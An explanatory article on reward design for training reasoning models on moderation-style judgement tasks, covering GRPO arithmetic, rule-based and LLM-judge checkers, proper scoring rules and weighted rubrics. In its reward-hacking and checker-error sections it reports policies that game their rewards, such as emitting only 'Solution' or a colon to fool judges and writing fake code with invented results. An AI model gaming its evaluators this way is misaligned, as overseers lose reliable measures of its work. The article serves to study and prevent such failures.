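# Rule-based and LLM-judged rewards for training reasoning models on open-ended judgement tasks

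## Background: training a model to reach a verdict and give reasons

A reasoning model is a large language model (LLM) that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can score an attempt by comparing its answer with a known one. But people also want models to handle questions without that kind of answer key, such as whether a post breaks a site's rules, which of two replies is better, or whether a nurse should tell a family what a patient asked her to keep quiet. The score for these questions can come from a rule-based reward, which a fixed program computes, or from an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads the output and grades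 it.

### The task and the three parts of an output

In a judgement task, a model must weigh considerations, return a verdict and give reasons for it. The verdict may be a label, a score, a choice between options or a probability.

In an invented example, a platform has this rule on harassment: "Do not degrade private individuals or urge others to contact them. Criticism of how someone does a public job is fine." A user posts: "Dana on the front desk at the Elm Street clinic lost my referral AGAIN. She picks up from nine. Let her know how you feel." The model has to decide whether the post breaks the rule and explain its decision to the user. The answer isn't obvious because the post is partly a complaint about bad service and partly an invitation for others to contact her.

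The model's output has three parts. The private reasoning is the text the model writes before answering, which users usually don't see. Here the model might consider whether a receptionist counts as a private individual and whether "let her know" amounts to urging contact. The verdict is the label, "violation" or "no violation". The written justification is the explanation shown to the user, in this case that the post names a private person, gives her hours and asks others to contact her, which the rule forbids.

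A model's justification need not summarize its reasoning. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the model first gives its decision and is then prompted for two or three sentences of explanation and verbatim quotations from the rules. That prompt includes the instruction "Do not describe your reasoning process or alternatives you considered." A model can therefore give a clear justification after a muddled chain of thought, so the two need separate scores.

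Many systems produce reasoning and a verdict but no separate explanation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation models at Meta that take in an instruction, the written rules and the content, then produce reasoning followed by a block of true/false fields. The reasoning is the only prose these models produce, so it also has to serve as the explanation.

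### Reinforcement learning, one update at a time

The model in training is called the policy. Platforms also call their written rules "policies", but here the policy is always the model. In one training step, the trainer gives the policy a prompt, such as the harassment rule and Dana's post. The policy writes several complete outputs, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its words with some randomness. A reward function assigns each rollout a number. The optimiser then makes a small adjustment to the policy's parameters, called the update, so that high-reward rollouts become more probable and low-reward ones less probable.

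The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. This training loop never gives the policy an example answer to copy. The reward only ranks what the policy has produced, so training cannot reinforce a way of reasoning that the policy never tries.

How hard should the update push each rollout? The most common answer in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a less memory-hungry variant of an older algorithm called PPO. PPO trains an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For G rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group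 mean $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose expert moderators have labelled Dana's post a violation, and suppose the reward gives half a point for the right verdict and half a point for a justification that holds up. Four rollouts come back:

| Rollout | Verdict | Justification | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
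| A | violation | cites the ban on urging contact | 1 | 0.375 | 0.90 |
| B | no violation | treats the post as criticism of a public job | 0 | −0.625 | −1.51 |
| C | violation | alleges a threat that the post does not contain | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.30 |
| D | violation | cites the ban and quotes the offending line | 1 | 0.375 | 0.90 |

The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.415. Rollout C is the one to look at. It has the right verdict and a positive reward, and the update still makes it less likely, because the rest of its group did better on average. If the other three had all scored 0, the very same output would have had an advantage of 1.73. (These figures divide by G when computing the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention; dividing by G − 1 gives 0.78, −1.31, −0.26 and 0.78, with the same signs and order.)

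GRPO applies that single number to every token (word fragment) in the rollout. In a judgement task, this means that if rollout A reached "violation" through a silly inference in its private reasoning, that inference becomes more likely along with everything else in the rollout, even though no part of the reward measured it.

When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the rewards have no spread, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, quantify this for right-or-wrong rewards. If *k* of *G* rollouts are right, the update is a direction (away from the wrong rollouts, towards the right ones) multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With eight rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when only one is right, and zero when all agree.

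This is compatible with the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which describes the division by the standard deviation as favouring questions with little variation in correctness. A lone right answer among eight gets a large advantage, 2.65, and the division gives such a group more influence than it would otherwise have. But the group as a whole still pushes the policy less than an evenly split one.

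Silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward, are common. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a policy that judges a given post correctly 90% of the time will produce identical rewards in about 43% of its groups of eight. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, Liu and colleagues kept only the 61 of 677 training examples, less than a tenth, on which a model's sampled verdicts disagreed. Training on those gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.88, about the same as the 0.87 from the full set.

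### What a program can check, and what needs a judge

DeepSeek used simple rewards to train R1-Zero. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer, given in a fixed format such as a box, with the known answer. For code, it ran test cases. A second reward checked that the reasoning sat between the right tags. The answer and code checks work because they largely establish whether a solution is correct and are hard to pass by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is almost never right.

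A program can do some of the same work on Dana's post. It can compare the verdict with the experts' label, confirm that the output has the required format, count words, and search the rule for any clause the justification quotes, but it can't determine whether that clause applies to the post.

A verdict that matches the label is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a coin flip gets a two-way verdict right half the time. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, use the term "spurious reasoning" for a correct answer reached through flawed logic, which can easily occur with binary labels. The label is also somebody's judgement. At Meta, policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, reviewers then train for a couple of months, and their labels often go through several rounds of correction. Liu and colleagues note that moderation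 has no "safety compiler" to catch an invalid step between the post and the verdict.

They also report that when they rewarded only the matching label, performance soon hit a ceiling and the model's explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. The outputs ended up as near-empty text followed by True or False. Shorter outputs might suit a platform that wanted only the label, but a platform that has to give Dana's critic a reason needs the explanation too.

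An LLM judge can cover that half by reading the reasoning or the justification and scoring it, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. It can detect that the threat alleged in rollout C isn't in the post. But the judge is also a language model and has its own weaknesses. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt and answers they wrote themselves, and they struggle to grade questions they could not solve.

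Moderation systems therefore tend to use both kinds of reward. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for screening video advertisements, combines a rule-based correctness reward with a critique guided by written principles and a format check. Liu and colleagues settled on a reward that combines label accuracy, format, length and a rubric score for the reasoning.

### Reward hacking

Training adjusts a policy using only the reward, which may differ from what its developers wanted. If an easy behaviour scores well, training will produce and strengthen it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while failing to improve, or even harming, what the reward was meant to measure.

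*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a policy that stopped answering questions while being trained on scores from an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The policy wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept giving them positive rewards. The researchers later found that a single colon could fool some judges, even when the judges had a reference answer for comparison.

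When a policy hacks its reward, the reward curve looks like that of a successful run, so detecting the problem requires a measurement from outside the training loop. Careful experiments therefore use two separate judges. The training judge's scores drive the updates, while the reference judge, a stronger model or panel, is used only to check the results. An independent benchmark can serve the same purpose. DeepSeek found that a policy was hacking one of its reward models because the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

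### From human preferences to rubrics

Concern about hackable rewards predates language-model training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned that a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that maximises the reward without doing what people want. They instead learned the reward from human choices. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The policy could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward too, so the team had to keep collecting comparisons during training to prevent this.

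The same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way to train chat assistants. It typically took tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody could tell from reading them what the assistant was being trained to do. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with an AI's, but kept human labels for helpfulness. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, showed a model two responses together with a principle, asked which response fitted it better, and trained the reward model on those choices. The criteria were now a short text that a person could read, dispute and edit, though the AI's judgements still reached the policy through a learned reward model.

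In January 2025, DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, arguing that they invite reward hacking in long training runs and take a lot of resources to retrain. Trained with only rule-based rewards, its R1-Zero model improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. That result did much to make rule-based rewards the default for reasoning models. But when DeepSeek trained R1, it used reward models for general requests, where no program could check the answer. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

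From 2025 on, rubrics were the main way researchers tried to close that gap. Rubrics come from school assessment, and evaluators of language models had already used them to grade medical conversations, among other things. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied them to training. A judge scores each rollout against criteria written for that prompt, and the score is the reward. On this view, exact answer-checking is a rubric with one criterion, which a program can check by comparing the output with a known answer.

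## Scoring the verdict against a reference answer

The verdict is the easiest part of an output to score, because the trainer usually has a reference answer to compare it with, such as the experts' label for Dana's post. The method of comparison depends on whether the task asks for a label, a score, a probability or a short free-text answer.

### Labels: exact match

When the verdict is a label, the usual reward is 1 for a match with the reference and 0 for anything else:

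$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's label and $a^*$ is the reference label. If the experts called Dana's post a violation, "violation" scores 1 and "no violation" scores 0. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a model that compares two answers. A program searches the "Judgement" section of the output for one of three labels (A wins, B wins or tie) and gives 2 points if the label matches the reference.

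Exact match tends to fail at finding the label. A rollout might end with "Violation." or "this breaks the harassment rule", and a strict program rewards neither. The best measurements of this problem come from mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning and tested them on four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With one library's default settings, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a full stop after a correct expression could get it rejected. One checker also accepted some wrong answers, such as 10,001 for 10,000, because it tolerated an error of one part in ten thousand.

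When a task has a short list of labels, telling the policy exactly what to write can avoid most of this. Answers that take many forms are harder to check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that wrong rejections are especially common once the policy gets stronger.

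### Scores: squared distance

Exact match wastes information when the verdict is a score. If the reference score is 7 out of 9, an answer of 6 is nearly right and an answer of 0 is badly wrong, but both would earn nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models to grade chat responses from 0 to 9, with a reward that falls with the square of the error:

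$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is invalid} \\ 1 - \dfrac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{(u - l)^2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the policy's score, $s$ is the reference score, and $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the scale, 0 and 9, so the largest possible squared error is 81. With a reference score of 7, an answer of 7 earns 1, an answer of 6 earns 0.99, 4 earns 0.89 and 0 earns 0.40. Anything other than a whole number from 0 to 9 earns −1, less than any valid answer can earn. This penalty seems to account for much of the reward's effect, since the team found that this stage of training mainly improved formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

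A squared penalty takes little off the reward for a small miss, but the effect on a GRPO update depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose the reference answer is 7. If four rollouts answer 7, 6, 6 and 0, their advantages are 0.61, 0.56, 0.56 and −1.73, so the update pushes hard against the 0 and hardly separates the exact answer from the near misses. If they answer 7, 7, 6 and 6, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a difference of 0.01 in reward.

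Yang and colleagues use plain distance for their scores, with a reward of $\max(0,\, 2 - |\hat{s} - s|)$. The exact score receives 2, a score one point away receives 1, and anything further away receives 0. The first group of rollouts would then have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This distinguishes an exact answer from a near miss more clearly, but a miss of two points gets the same reward as a miss of seven.

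### Probabilities: the Brier score

Some tasks ask for a probability, for instance the chance that the experts would call a post a violation. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which the best average score goes to whoever states the true probability. The Brier score is the best-known example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. As a reward:

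$$r = 1 - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose the experts label 70% of posts like Dana's as violations. An answer of 0.7 loses 0.09 when the label is "violation" and 0.49 when it isn't, for an average loss of 0.21. An answer of 1 loses 0.30 on average, and an answer of 0.5 loses 0.25. In general, if the true probability is $p$, the average loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so the policy does best by honestly reporting $p$. Without the squaring, the loss would be $|q - y|$, and the policy would do best by rounding 0.7 up to 1.

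Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, apply the same idea to a model's confidence in its own answer. The policy writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and with $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

A policy that gives an answer sure to be wrong, and states a confidence of 0, avoids any penalty but gets no reward. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right, stated with honest confidence, gets $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so the answer most likely to be right is the best choice. This isn't always true with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. Under that score, an honest fifty-fifty answer would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and the policy would do better with an answer that was sure to be wrong.

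On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several passages, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the combined reward had an average gap of 0.03 between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 0.37 when trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0% respectively). On six other datasets, correctness-only training widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward reduced it to 0.21. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that a plain 1-or-0 reward will cause overconfidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty and also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

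*Narrow Decision Models* argues that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when a model outputs a probability for every option and the trainer knows the label. Training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less noise. This method doesn't cover reasoning text, which the model still has to sample.

### Free text: a model that checks for a match

Suppose the task is to name the part of the rule that the post breaks, and the reference answer is "urging others to contact a private individual". A rollout that answers "telling people to ring her at work" is right, but a string comparison would not match it to the reference. The usual solution is to give an LLM the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and ask whether the two answers match. The reward is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. This is a narrower task than grading an essay, since the LLM only has to compare two answers.

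Model checkers make both kinds of mistake, but they tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

In the extreme case, reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, checkers gave credit to near-empty responses. Leading commercial models did this, as did some models trained specifically for checking, and larger models were often more vulnerable. Leaving the question out of the checker's prompt helped, but asking it to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. The researchers then retrained two checkers with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the opening sentence of a solution and marked as wrong. The new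 checkers accepted almost none of the near-empty responses, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders.

Those tests used fixed responses rather than a policy in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment in which policies were trained against a checker fine-tuned on known triggers. The fine-tuning cut false acceptances from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original checker. A new search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned checkers 9% to 31% of the time.

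*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends rules wherever they are accurate, and elsewhere a hybrid in which a model rechecks the answers that the rule rejects. It also recommends checkers that output a score directly over ones that write out a judgement, which proved easier to fool. The gains from a better checker can be modest. Gupta and Joshi put the hybrid's benefit at 2.3 points of accuracy, with training taking about a quarter longer.

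### How checker errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker accepts right verdicts with probability $t$, the true-positive rate, and wrong verdicts with probability $f$, the false-positive rate. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, a right verdict earns $t$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$. The expected gap is therefore

$$E[r \mid \text{right}] - E[r \mid \text{wrong}] = t - f$$

A perfect checker has a gap of 1. The rule-based checker in the comparison above has a gap of about 0.90, and the model checker has a gap of about 0.50 (0.838 − 0.336). A checker that accepts everything has a gap of zero, even though it never rejects a right answer.

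Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive that under GRPO the average advantage of right verdicts exceeds that of wrong ones by $(t-f)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a policy that is right half the time, the difference is 2 with a perfect checker and about 1 with the model checker. In their analysis, the outcome of training depends on the sign of $t - f$. If it is positive, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, but takes longer. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. In their experiments with random errors on Python tasks, the outcome switched at zero, as predicted.

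Other work supports this for random errors, with some qualifications. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and flipped all the rewards in randomly chosen groups. Flipping 20% of groups lowered scores by less than 1 point on average, and flipping 30% lowered them by about 2. The uncertainty is larger than either drop, and the claims in the paper's text are weaker than its title. In a small test on multiple-choice science questions, which are closer to judgement tasks, flipping 30% of groups made no visible difference.

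The distribution of errors mattered as well as their rate. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts, the final score fell by about 2 points. Flipping every reward in 10% of groups barely changed it, although $t - f$ is 0.8 in both cases. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, but the more numerous clean groups cancel out the effect. Individual flips distort the comparison between rollouts within each group.

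Systematic errors can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic and deliberately added faults to a perfect checker. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", one policy learned to write imitation code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the clean checker. In another run, the checker accepted numbers close to the right answer. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, and learning stalled. Restricting the accepted range to one side of the right answer lowered the initial error rate but made the outcome worse.

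The formula for the gap still holds in these runs, but $f$ changes during training because it is an average over the wrong answers that the policy currently gives. If the checker always rewards some of those answers, training makes them more common, $f$ rises towards 1 and the gap closes. Patterned rejections were usually less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected all answers in English, one model switched to Chinese and then continued to improve.

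Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Their correction relies on audits, which supply separate information about whether an answer is correct. It is uncertain how well these findings carry over to judgement tasks, because most of the training experiments that Gupta and Joshi reviewed were mathematical, and 44 of 46 used a model from the Qwen family.

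### When people disagree about the label

Sometimes the checker works and the reference label is the problem. If the label is a plain mistake, somebody can correct it, and Gupta and Joshi report that re-checking labels was the only remedy shown to work for wrong references. But re-checking won't settle a disputed label, for example if seven of ten experienced moderators call Dana's post a violation.

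Suppose moderators split 7–3 in favour of "violation". If the trainer uses the majority vote as the reference answer and scores by exact match, a rollout that sides with the three gets zero, the same as one that misreads the post entirely. If the trainer instead picks one moderator's label at random, "violation" scores 0.7 on average and "no violation" scores 0.3. Both methods push the policy towards saying "violation" every time, even though the moderators disagree.

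A probability can express the split. The proof by Damani and colleagues assumes only that each answer has some chance of matching the reference. It holds whether that chance comes from the model's ignorance or from disagreement among moderators, so the best probability to report for a 7–3 split is 0.7. But their experiments used factual and mathematical questions, so they don't test the idea on disputed ones.

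GRPO can undo this benefit. Suppose two rollouts answer 0.6 and 0.8, and the trainer scores both against one randomly chosen moderator's label. The label is "violation" seven times in ten, and 0.8 then scores 0.12 higher. It is "no violation" three times in ten, and 0.6 then scores 0.28 higher. The two answers have the same expected score (0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28), as they should, because both are equally far from the vote share of 0.7. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages 1 and −1 however large the gap in scores. The answer 0.8 then gets the higher average advantage because it scores higher more often, and the policy drifts towards certainty. The trainer can avoid this by leaving out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, or by scoring against the vote share itself with $1 - (q - 0.7)^2$.

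Scores have a related problem. If half the raters give 2 and half give 8, a reward based on squared distance is highest on average for a 5, which no rater chose. Even a policy that predicts the votes perfectly has only learned what moderators tend to say, not whether the three dissenters had the better argument.

### Right verdicts from unsound reasoning

Even with an undisputed label and a perfect checker, this kind of reward measures only whether the verdict is right. Suppose half of a policy's rollouts reason soundly and reach the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other half guess between two labels. Out of 100 rollouts, 45 are right through sound reasoning and 25 are right by luck, so about 36% of the right verdicts came from guesses. If guesses were right only 1% of the time, that share would be about 1%.

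Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the chance of reward in this way for multiple-choice questions. If $s$ is the share of rollouts that reason soundly, $a$ their accuracy and $g$ the success rate of the rest, the share of right verdicts with unsound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s\,a + (1-s)\,g}$$

With $a$ at 90%, the result depends heavily on both of the other numbers:

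| Success rate of unsound reasoning | 20% reason soundly | 50% reason soundly | 80% reason soundly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (two labels) | 69% | 36% | 12% |
| 10% (ten options) | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |

The noise calculation applies here too. A two-label verdict, used as a test of sound reasoning, has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.5, because a guess is right half the time. The gap between the two rates is only 0.4, compared with 0.89 when a guess is right 1% of the time.

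However, unsound reasoning often reaches the right verdict more than half the time. If 90% of posts on a platform are harmless, a policy that always answers "no violation" will be right 90% of the time. Guo and colleagues trained models on two-option questions, tested them on ten-option ones, and found that the choice of wrong option in training affected the scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and Qwen2-7B 39.9% when trained with the least tempting wrong option, compared with 53.2% and 47.0% with the most tempting. A random wrong option did nearly as well as the most tempting one, so most of the benefit came from avoiding obviously wrong options. A moderation team can't invent new labels, but it could apply the same idea by choosing posts on which a superficial reading leads to the wrong verdict.

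*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested a two-label task in which a policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Because the rules were code, the researchers could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision and compare them with the policy's reasons. A reward for the right decision alone was no better than chance at telling a good explanation from a bad one. The policy also got nearly every decision right from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. Under that reward, its score for accurate reasons went from 0.73 to 0.71, while a reward for the reasons themselves raised it to 0.87. The policy was a small model that already knew the task, so the lack of signal is more extreme than it would be on harder cases.

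*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found a similar problem on questions that combine text and images, where the policy did have room to improve. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy, but not the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning.

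## Scoring open-ended text with an LLM judge and a rubric

Checking the verdict doesn't score the reasons given for it. Those reasons have no answer key, because two moderators could explain the ruling on Dana's post in different words and both be right. Trainers therefore use an LLM judge to score the text. The judge has to return a number, because GRPO needs one for every rollout.

### Ratings and comparisons

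The simplest method is direct rating, in which the judge is given the prompt and one output and asked to rate the output's quality as a whole number *s* from 1 to 10. The trainer rescales *s* to between 0 and 1, for instance with $(s-1)/9$, so a 7 becomes 0.67. Wolfe recommends having the judge explain its evaluation before giving the score, which tends to make the score more accurate.

Such a prompt doesn't specify what a good justification contains, so one judge may give credit for a courteous tone and another for quoting the rule. Judges also favour certain scores. Wolfe notes that a judge may answer mostly 3 on a five-point scale. This causes problems for GRPO, because a group of identical scores provides no learning signal. In a group of fifteen 7s and one 8, the 8 gets an advantage of 3.87, even if the judge had only a slight reason for preferring that response.

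The judge can rate the policy's justification by comparing it with a reference answer, a good justification written by an expert or a stronger model. However, the judge may mark down a sound justification for reasoning differently from the reference.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs. The trainer can then score each rollout by the share of its comparisons that it wins. In the four rollouts from the first section, A and D cite the ban on urging contact, B reports no violation, and C alleges a threat that isn't in the post. If D beats the other three, A beats B and C, and C beats B, the win rates for D, A, C and B are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

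Win rates reflect only the order of the justifications, so four excellent ones would get exactly the same advantages as these four, as long as the judge could rank them. Comparing every pair also takes many calls to the judge. A group of 16 rollouts has 120 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders to offset position bias takes 240 calls. Comparing each rollout with a single fixed answer takes far fewer.

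### The weighted rubric

A rubric replaces the general question about quality with several specific ones. Chen and colleagues distinguish analytic rubrics, which grade an output on several dimensions, from atomic rubrics, in which every item is a yes-or-no question. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses the yes-or-no kind. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, item $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the output earns:

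$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The paper sorts items into four categories and gives each a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. With those weights, a rubric for justifying the ruling on Dana's post might look like this. (Suppose that C mentions the request for contact and the ban before it alleges the threat.)

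| Item | Category and weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the post asks readers to contact Dana | Essential, 1.0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Names the ban on urging contact as the rule broken | Essential, 1.0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Explains why the exception for criticising a public job doesn't apply | Important, 0.7 | no | no | no | no |
| Quotes the offending line | Optional, 0.3 | no | no | no | yes |
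| Alleges nothing that the post doesn't contain | Pitfall, 0.9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Reward** | out of 3.9 points | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| **Advantage** | | 0.73 | −1.51 | −0.28 | 1.06 |

The all-or-nothing scoring in the first section gave A and D the same score, but the rubric separates them. The rubric also shows the trainer that none of the four responses dealt with the exception, the hardest part of the case. But because all four failed that item, it doesn't affect the advantages.

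The pitfall item describes what a good output does, so satisfying it earns points. It could instead describe the mistake ("alleges something that the post doesn't contain") and have a weight of −0.9. The denominator would then include only the positive weights, so that a perfect output still scores 1. C would get (2.0 − 0.9)/3.0 = 0.37, while A, B and D would get 0.67, 0 and 0.77.

The two versions of the score produce identical advantages under GRPO, even though a blank justification earns 0.23 under the first and 0 under the second. The first score is always the second multiplied by 3.0/3.9, plus 0.9/3.9. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. The choice of version matters if the trainer raises negative scores to zero, leaves out the division or adds the rubric score to other rewards.

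This rubric also assumes that one verdict is correct. If three moderators in ten think the rule allows the post, a justification of their view can satisfy at most the first, fourth and fifth items, so it can't score above 0.56, however well argued it is. A rubric for a disputed case would need items that either side could satisfy, such as whether the justification addresses the strongest argument against its verdict.

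### Who adds up the items

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares two ways of turning the rubric items into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers each item separately and a program applies the formula. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list, with the category labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10.

Explicit aggregation lets the trainer see where every point came from and change a weight without changing the judge. But somebody has to choose the weights, and it's hard to justify making an important item worth 0.7 rather than 0.5. A sum also lets points from other items offset a serious fault, which is how Rollout C gets half marks despite falsely accusing someone of making a threat.

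Work can therefore earn a respectable total and still be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and the leading models earned about two-thirds of the rubric's points. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of six models had met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

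Under implicit aggregation, the judge can decide that an invented accusation ruins a justification, but it can also ignore the weights, and its single rating doesn't show which it did. The method takes one call per rollout, or 16 calls for a group of 16, while asking about each item separately takes 120 at the paper's average of 7.5 items. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall in the paper's experiments. The researchers call fixed weighted sums brittle but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the practitioner.

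### Writing the rubric

Experts can write rubrics by hand. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing models, comes with about 48,000 criteria from clinicians. Writing that many criteria takes a lot of clinicians' time, so *Rubrics as Rewards* used language models to write the rubrics for its training prompts. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions.

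The writer model receives a question and a reference answer and is instructed to write 7 to 20 rubric items. Each item must make sense on its own, so that a judge without expert knowledge can check it. Together, the items should cover accuracy, reasoning, completeness and style. The models wrote 7.5 items on average, so they mostly stopped near the minimum.

In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer has a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (a unit for dissolved salts), calculated from a formula, and a recommended starting dose of about 150. The rubric lists both the formula and the figure of 150 as essential. If the reference dose were wrong, every rollout would have to give the wrong dose to meet the rubric.

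Rubric criteria can also come from sources other than a reference answer. Chen and colleagues group rubrics by whether their criteria come from the task's requirements, the behaviour of models or outside standards such as statutes. A moderation rubric could use all three. The item about urging contact comes from the platform's rule, while the item about invented allegations is the kind a trainer adds after reading a few hundred rollouts like C.

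Rubric items about pitfalls are easy to score with the wrong sign. *Rubrics as Rewards* states that its pitfall items describe good behaviour, so satisfying them adds to the score. Its published science example fits this, since it says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. But the item in the bicarbonate example reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast, so a positive weight rewards answers that leave out the warning. A negative weight would fix that item but make the science item penalise good answers. If the judge saw the items as published, some of them gave worse answers higher scores.

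### What training on rubrics achieved

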